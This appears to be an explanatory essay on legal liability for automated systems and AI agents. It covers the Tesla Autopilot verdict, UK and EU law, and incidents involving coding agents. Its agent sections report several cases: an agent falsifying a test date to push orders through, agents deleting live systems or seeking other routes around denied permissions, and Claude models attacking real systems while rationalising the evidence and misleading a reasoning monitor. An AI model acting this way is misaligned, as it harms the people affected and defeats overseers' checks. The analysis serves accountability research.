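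Tesla's second argument was that McGee was the only cause. His hands had been on the wheel for at least 20 seconds, his foot was on the accelerator, and he had braked to a stop at that sign dozens of times before. Tesla called the plaintiffs' experts speculative, and one of them, Mary Cummings, had conceded before the trial that she could not know whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. Nobody can know that about a particular driver, but drivers have an obvious reason not to look away for long when the car does not steer itself. A harm can also have more than one cause, so the jury did not have to think Autopilot was the main one, and evidently it did not think so.

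Tesla's third argument was that it had no duty to warn of a danger as obvious as speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone, and that it had warned drivers anyway, in the manual and on the screen. McGee had never read the manual, and under Florida precedent an inadequate warning cannot have caused the harm if the person did not read it. Tesla counted one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds. According to the pretrial evidence, though, the last of these came about 66 seconds before impact, apart from a visual alert when Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact. McGee's failure to read the manual does not show that he would have ignored an alarm about the parked car.

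Tesla also argued that the plaintiffs had prejudiced the jury with accusations that it hid crash data, with Elon Musk's remarks about future cars, and with accidents unlike this one. It stressed that the judge had found no bad faith in its handling of the data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that two months later the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Her decision weakens Tesla's argument, but a company's behavior after a crash is still poor evidence of whether its car was defective.

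Tesla said that the jury had found losses of $129 million when the plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for only $109 million, and that the evidence could support at most $69 million. It argued against any punitive damages because Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and Tesla said it had followed industry standards. A Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages earlier in 2025 in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case.

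Failing that, Tesla asked the court to limit the punitive damages in one of two ways. The first was Florida's cap, which is generally three times the compensation. Tesla would multiply only its own share of the compensation, for a cap of $127.71 million. The plaintiffs would multiply the full $129 million, for a cap of $387 million, which is well above the $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla replied that, under the plaintiffs' method, a company only 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss could owe $900,000 in punitive damages on top of $3,000 in compensation. For the second limit, Tesla argued that the US Constitution allows punitive damages in this case no larger than its share of the compensation.

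Any safety feature, even a seat belt, may make some drivers more reckless, and Tesla said that makers would stop adding such features if they had to pay for the harm those drivers caused. The Chamber of Commerce calls such liability an "innovation tax". Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages better and safer products. Both effects are possible. Penalising Tesla for offering Autopilot would discourage such features, but penalising it for letting people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads would mainly encourage restrictions on where it can be used. The verdict does not show which of the plaintiffs' theories the jury accepted.

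### The ruling and the appeal

Judge Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's brief (2026) concerns only the punitive damages. The foundation says that Judge Bloom distinguished *Banner* as a dispute over what a plaintiff may plead before trial, and objects that the plaintiff in *Banner* had already finished collecting evidence.

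The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety, as Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, reports. In November Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict and blamed the driver's recklessness, according to Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. The appeal is still pending. Besides ordering a new trial, the court could leave Tesla owing very different amounts:

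| Possible result | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold the judgment | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Limit them to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Remove them | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |
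| Find Tesla not liable | None | None | None |

Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla has settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026.

### An override in Texas

A 2026 crash in Texas looks similar, but the case against the driver is stronger. A Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

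McGee also pressed the accelerator, but by no more than 20%, and Autopilot kept steering. His case depended on whether Autopilot, while still partly in control, had encouraged him to look away. When a driver floors the accelerator, it's much harder to argue that the automation caused the crash by doing its part badly.

However, the finding establishes only what the driver's foot did, not why, so it does not settle liability in Texas. If the driver mistook one pedal for the other or misunderstood what the car was doing, the case would raise different questions about the design than if the driver meant to speed. American law also bars lawyers from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use its investigators' factual findings.

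### Moving the duty to drive

American courts divided the blame for the Key Largo crash six years after it happened. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles part of the division before any crash by changing who is legally responsible for the driving.

Before a car can legally drive itself under the Act, the government must authorise it as able to travel safely and lawfully without anyone monitoring it. It must drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car must have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how the car behaves when it drives itself. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information is a crime, and senior managers can be guilty of it too.

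The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person is immune from prosecution for how it drives, including for speeding or dangerous driving, but remains responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. If the car asks the user to take over, it must give them enough time and be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond. Once that time runs out, the user is responsible for the driving again. These rules address Bainbridge's objection that a person who has only been monitoring cannot take over instantly. They also go further than her remedies, because the user does not have to monitor the road at all.

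The immunity covers criminal offences, not compensation. Under a separate 2018 act, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. Victims therefore don't have to prove a defect in the software to get paid.

The Act would not have protected McGee, because his car only assisted him, and in Britain the driver of such a car keeps full responsibility. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to make people think it can drive itself when it is not authorised to. That rule addresses the confusion that the Florida plaintiffs blamed on Tesla. The British government aims to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

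This approach has the advantage of giving the duty to whoever controls the car. Its weakness is the handover between car and driver, because liability depends on whether the car was driving itself at the relevant moment and whether it adequately asked the driver to take over. Reliable records will be as important as they were in Florida.

### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) keeps strict liability and makes it easier to use against software companies. It explicitly treats software as a product, whether supplied in a device or over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A maker can be liable for defects that arise after the sale if they result from its updates or its failure to supply updates needed for safety. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability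 to keep learning, which makes it harder for a company to use Matthias's argument as a defence.

An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product violates safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctions in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

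This could decide the case of the pharmacist's patient. The patient cannot read the program's code, but a court could order the company to hand over its test records, including the tester's warning. The patient would not have to show that any particular manager was careless.

Unlike Florida law, the directive does not reduce a company's liability to the victim when someone else's act contributed to the harm, though the company can seek a contribution from that person under national law. A maker in Tesla's position would therefore have owed the victims all of their compensation, not 33%, and would have had to pursue the driver for his share. The amount owed would probably still have been smaller, because the directive does not provide for punitive damages and European courts usually award far less for pain and grief. In the pharmacy, the company could not reduce what it owes the patient by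 pointing to the pharmacist's approval.

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so both sets of rules will be in use for years. If a country misses the deadline, victims cannot enforce the new directive directly against a private company, but courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

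### A legal duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they cause harm. For high-risk systems, it divides human oversight duties between the provider, which is roughly the designer, and the deployer. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its advice, and stop it. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

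This legal duty is close to what Billings wanted for pilots. A hospital that gave its pharmacist a button to hold prescriptions, but only one minute for each one, would struggle to claim that she had the necessary support. The duty concerning automation bias looks weaker, because reminders to check made little difference in Skitka's experiments.

The Act may not apply to her program as it stands. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, and multiplying a weight by five is such a rule. The Act would cover a version that learned doses from patients' responses, and that version would probably count as high-risk because it would be a medical device. The Product Liability Directive covers both versions.

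The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Breaching the duties can lead to fines, but the Act does not give victims a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on compensation in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A breach may still help a victim, because it can lead a court to presume that a product was defective under the Product Liability Directive.

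### Doctors who follow or reject advice

A clinician's own liability usually depends on negligence, which means acting in a way that a reasonable professional in the same field would not have. Neither following a program nor rejecting it is automatically a defence. Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, so the best evidence of how jurors might react comes from experiments.

In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Participants thought better of doctors who followed AI advice to give standard care than of those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection.

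In a 2025 study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed version, about 56% held the radiologist liable when there was no AI. That share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and rose to 73% when the AI had found it.

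Part of that reaction is reasonable, because a radiologist alerted to a bleed had more reason to look again. But jurors who know that the AI was right can easily forget how often it is wrong. When the researchers also told them the AI's false alarm rate, the share who found the radiologist liable fell from 73% to about 49%. A hospital that keeps no record of false alarms may therefore leave its doctors without an important part of their defence.

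The hospital's procedures can matter too. In a follow-up published in 2026, about three-quarters of mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available. About half did when the radiologist had read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The radiologist missed the same bleed in both versions. Reading every scan twice takes longer, and the hospital usually decides whether there is time.

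Like the earlier experiments on blame, these studies used short written cases and do not predict real verdicts. Still, a doctor who learned of them would have a reason to follow an AI's warning despite disagreeing with it. That could prevent some missed diagnoses, but it would also lead to unnecessary tests and make the doctor less useful as a check on the AI.

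## Who answers for an AI agent's actions: developer, deployer or user

The radiologists in those experiments still read the scans themselves. An AI agent can carry out a whole task, so the person in charge may see only a request to approve a step, or the finished result. Suppose the hospital replaces its dosing program with an agent that reads each prescription, calculates the dose and orders the drug. One order stalls because the patient has no recent kidney test. The agent's instructions are to clear the queue, so it enters last year's result under today's date, and the order goes through. The pharmacist sees only that 40 orders were completed.

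Nobody wrote a rule telling the agent to reuse old tests. An agent's behaviour comes largely from training, and it can pursue its goal in ways nobody thought of, so its permissions matter a great deal. The agent could not have made this mistake if the hospital had let it read test results but not enter them.

In the original case, one software company did nearly all the designing. With an agent, several parties share that work:

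| Party | What it controls | How it could have prevented the error |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training and testing of the underlying AI model | Train the model not to work around a missing safeguard |
| Product builder | The instructions, tools and screens around the model | Make the agent stop and ask when a test is missing |
| Deployer (the hospital) | The agent's permissions, the records and the pace of work | Give the agent read-only access to test results |
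| User (the pharmacist) | Her requests and approvals | Open the order, if she has the time and a reason to |

The hospital is now partly a designer, because the permissions it sets help determine what the agent does. The model developer never sees the hospital's records, and the hospital can't inspect the model's training, so each can plausibly say that someone else was better placed to prevent the error.

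The question is simpler when one person is both deployer and user. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes what happened when an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent erased the live site and years of course data instead of cleaning up duplicates. Grigorev, who later recovered the data, wrote that he had "over-relied" on the agent and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out changes from start to finish. His self-criticism seems fair, because he could have set the agent to ask first. An employee whose company had chosen those settings would be less to blame.

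### The Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) two months earlier. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the story, which relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated such tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineers. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

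Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said that the outage had affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. After the outage, AWS required peer review for access to the live systems that customers rely on.

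The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

The outage, as reported, required both those permissions and a decision to use them to delete the environment. Amazon addressed only the permissions when it replied, correctly, that an engineer who had them could have deleted the environment by hand. It also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. That became harder to accept in June, when Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, described agents that fixate on one destructive step. In his example, reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, an agent asked to upgrade a database tries to delete and recreate it. If the agent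 learns that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do it.

Blaming "user error" also relieves Amazon of less responsibility than it would most software makers. Amazon built Kiro, deployed it and employed the engineer, so blaming the user shifts responsibility from its product to its own staff. Amazon has a reason to prefer that explanation because it sells Kiro to other companies.

### What an investigator could conclude

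The substitution test is whether a similar engineer would probably have done the same, and there are signs that many would. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that in both outages engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which only 48% said they always checked AI-assisted code before committing it, although 96% did not trust it to be correct. But failing to check code is a smaller lapse than letting an agent delete a live system.

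The result depends on what the engineer saw. If Kiro displayed a plan to delete the environment and the engineer approved it, most colleagues would probably have rejected it, so the engineer fails the test. If the team routinely let Kiro work without asking, and the engineer did not know how much it could delete, the engineer passes. It is unclear from either account which happened.

Looking for latent conditions reveals more from the same evidence. By Amazon's own account, someone had given a role overly broad permissions before the engineer began work. If the newspaper is right, AWS had also given agents their users' full permissions and let the agents act without a second approval. According to The Decoder, the new safeguards are hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. The safeguards do suggest that peer review could have prevented the outage, but a careful company would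 also add safeguards after a purely human mistake.

TechTarget points out that Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon's internal review is not public, so outsiders don't know what the engineer asked for, who configured the role or whether anyone had warned about it. The senior employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable" only after they had happened. The evidence is enough to conclude that the deployer's controls failed, but not to judge whether the engineer was careless.

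A second dispute, in March 2026, concerned Amazon's shopping site, which had four serious incidents in a week. According to the Financial Times, an internal document initially named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Roytburg (2026) reports both this and the company's denials in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon said that only one incident involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed wrong advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It called the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. If the tool did not show the age of its source, the engineer was in much the same position as the pharmacist who could not see the patient's weight.

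### When the model's conduct contributes

Anthropic has published far more about four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find hidden information on a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the test environment, which an outside partner had built, connected. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without the safeguards it puts on its released products.

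In July 2026 Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. In September it changed its mind and said it thought the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued the task recklessly.

Some of the evidence came from rerunning the models from points in the original records with altered information. One model largely carried on as signs that its surroundings were real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. Another had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. That model attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The original instructions had not specified which systems were off limits, so better instructions might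 have prevented some of the harm in that case.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environment had been properly isolated. It also says that Claude should behave appropriately when other safeguards fail. These positions are compatible because either proper isolation or appropriate behaviour by Claude could have stopped the harm. The partner and Anthropic share responsibility for the isolation, and Anthropic alone trained the models.

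It is less clear how much Anthropic should have foreseen. It had previously reported milder versions of both kinds of misbehaviour, but its pre-release tests gave no sign of anything this severe, and it could not find a single cause in the training. If foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough for blame, Anthropic can be blamed for relying on isolation it had not secured. A stricter standard of foreseeability would give it a partial excuse. The assessment is also Anthropic's judgment of its own models, although it has given the evaluation group METR access to investigate independently.

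Investigators can ask a pharmacist why an approval made sense to her, and allow for faulty memory. An agent often leaves a written record of its reasoning, which can mislead investigators who take it at face value, even though it looks like better evidence than memory. Anthropic made this mistake in its first account, and later changed its mind.

A model cannot answer for the harm it causes, even if people call it reckless. It cannot pay compensation, and Brandwine points out that agents do not fear losing a job or going to prison. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that words borrowed from psychology lead organisations to misjudge agents. An employee's good record may be evidence of a character that will stay reliable in a new situation, whereas an agent's record shows only how it performs in familiar conditions. This contrast may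 be overstated, because people also behave unpredictably in new situations. But a hospital would be unwise to let its agent enter test results just because it handled the last 500 orders well.

### Reviewing agents' work at volume

Brandwine told The Register in June 2026 that people asked to approve each of an agent's actions as a safeguard start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to emergency-room nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. His account agrees with the older research on monitoring, but he gave no measurements. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, adds that Amazon would sell more agents if its customers stopped checking every step.

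Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Amazon gives every agent its own identity, and the company's logs record on whose behalf the agent acted. He said that if his agent's script caused an outage, he would still be responsible. This is reasonable for a senior engineer who decides what the agent may do. But a junior engineer whose employer sets the permissions and the workload could become a moral crumple zone, despite the better records. Amazon also limits what each agent can do, and those limits do more to prevent harm than logging who is responsible.

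He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied code review at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of the changes as written by AI.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
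|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have read those changes carefully and had nothing to say, but they put their names to many more changes without any increase in visible scrutiny.

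The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Human review may have been catching few serious faults, the AI reviewers may have caught them instead, or the faults may remain as latent conditions. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out some loss of quality, because many defects and outages do not lead to reversals. The number of reversals per developer rose, but more slowly than the number of changes. The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI, with many new projects and no limits on spending.

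Code review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. Because both fell, reviewers' workload may matter more than whether AI helped write the code.

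When people do review AI-written code, they do not necessarily take less care over it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. He et al. found that AI-written changes spent about 20% longer in review than comparable ones by the same developer.

Using another AI for the review carries its own risk, because one misleading input can fool both systems. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the most serious of the four incidents. The model's insistence that its surroundings were simulated misled the monitor too. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

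### A chatbot and a statute

Courts have said little so far about harm caused by AI agents. The best-known decision on a related question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying the ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

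A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that the tribunal held that the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. One of Air Canada's arguments in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal, quoted by the law firm Lerners, called "a remarkable submission".

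The correct policy was on another page of the airline's website, but the tribunal did not expect Moffatt to check one part of the site against another. That reasoning favours users who have no particular reason to doubt what a company's system tells them. But the decision does not bind other courts, and Barry Sookman's blog (2024) describes it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. It also concerned only the deployer, so it would not have settled how much any outside supplier of the chatbot owed the airline.

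California has ruled out a similar defence by statute. AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law therefore covers all four parties in the hospital, including the pharmacist.

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that no court had tested this defence. Legislators wanted to exclude it before courts spent years deciding whether an AI's decision could break the link between a company's conduct and the harm. The law does not say who should pay. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's fault. A model developer could not argue that the agent entered the old kidney test by itself, but it could argue that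 nobody could have foreseen that an agent would do so. Defendants could therefore still use the argument behind responsibility gaps by presenting it as an argument about foreseeability.

### Strict liability or user fault

TechNet, a group of technology executives, opposed AB 316 because it thought the bill would impose strict liability and prevent companies from raising foreseeability, careful design and user error. The final text explicitly lets defendants raise foreseeability and other people's fault, and a plaintiff who sues for negligence must still prove it. Some people favour strict liability for AI, and it could be justified by the argument, made by supporters of AB 316, that those who profit from an AI should not escape liability by blaming its autonomy. Another reason for strict liability is that a victim who can't inspect a model's training may be unable to prove that anyone was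 careless.

The argument for holding users at fault is that they choose the task and know their own systems. If they never had to pay for damage, they would have less reason to limit what an agent can do. This argument applies much better to Grigorev, who controlled the settings, than to the pharmacist. It also matters who suffers the loss. A business can negotiate terms with its supplier in case the agent deletes the business's files, but the hospital's patient has no such opportunity.

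The two rules can lead to different precautions. Suppose 1,000 businesses use an agent, and each has a 1% chance a year of the agent destroying $100,000 worth of other people's data. The expected loss is $1 million a year. The product builder could prevent 90% of it by adding a lock on deletions for $200,000 a year. The businesses could prevent the same share by managing the agent's permissions more tightly, but at $500 each this would cost $500,000 in total, so the lock is the better choice.

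But if only the businesses are liable for carelessness, the builder has little legal reason to add the lock. Each business would be negligent under Learned Hand's test for failing to spend $500 to avoid an expected loss of $900. If tighter permissions cost each business only $50, the businesses should manage them. Making the builder liable could still work, because the builder can ship the agent with narrow permissions by default. A user cannot redesign the product, even if liable for everything.

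That is a good reason to put much of the liability on product builders, but less of it on model developers, who may not know how a builder will use their model. A court could reduce what a careless deployer recovers from the builder, so that strict liability would not excuse a deployer who gave the agent reckless permissions. Under strict liability for defective products, as in the European Union, a court must still decide what counts as a defect. An agent that makes one serious error in 10,000 orders might be defective if a better design were available, or it might be much safer than the pharmacists it replaced.

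The simplest arrangement for the patient would be to claim from the hospital and let it recover money from its suppliers. To do so, the hospital would need records of what the agent read, what it was allowed to do and which approvals it requested. It is most likely to get them if it demands them in the contract, before the agent handles its first order.
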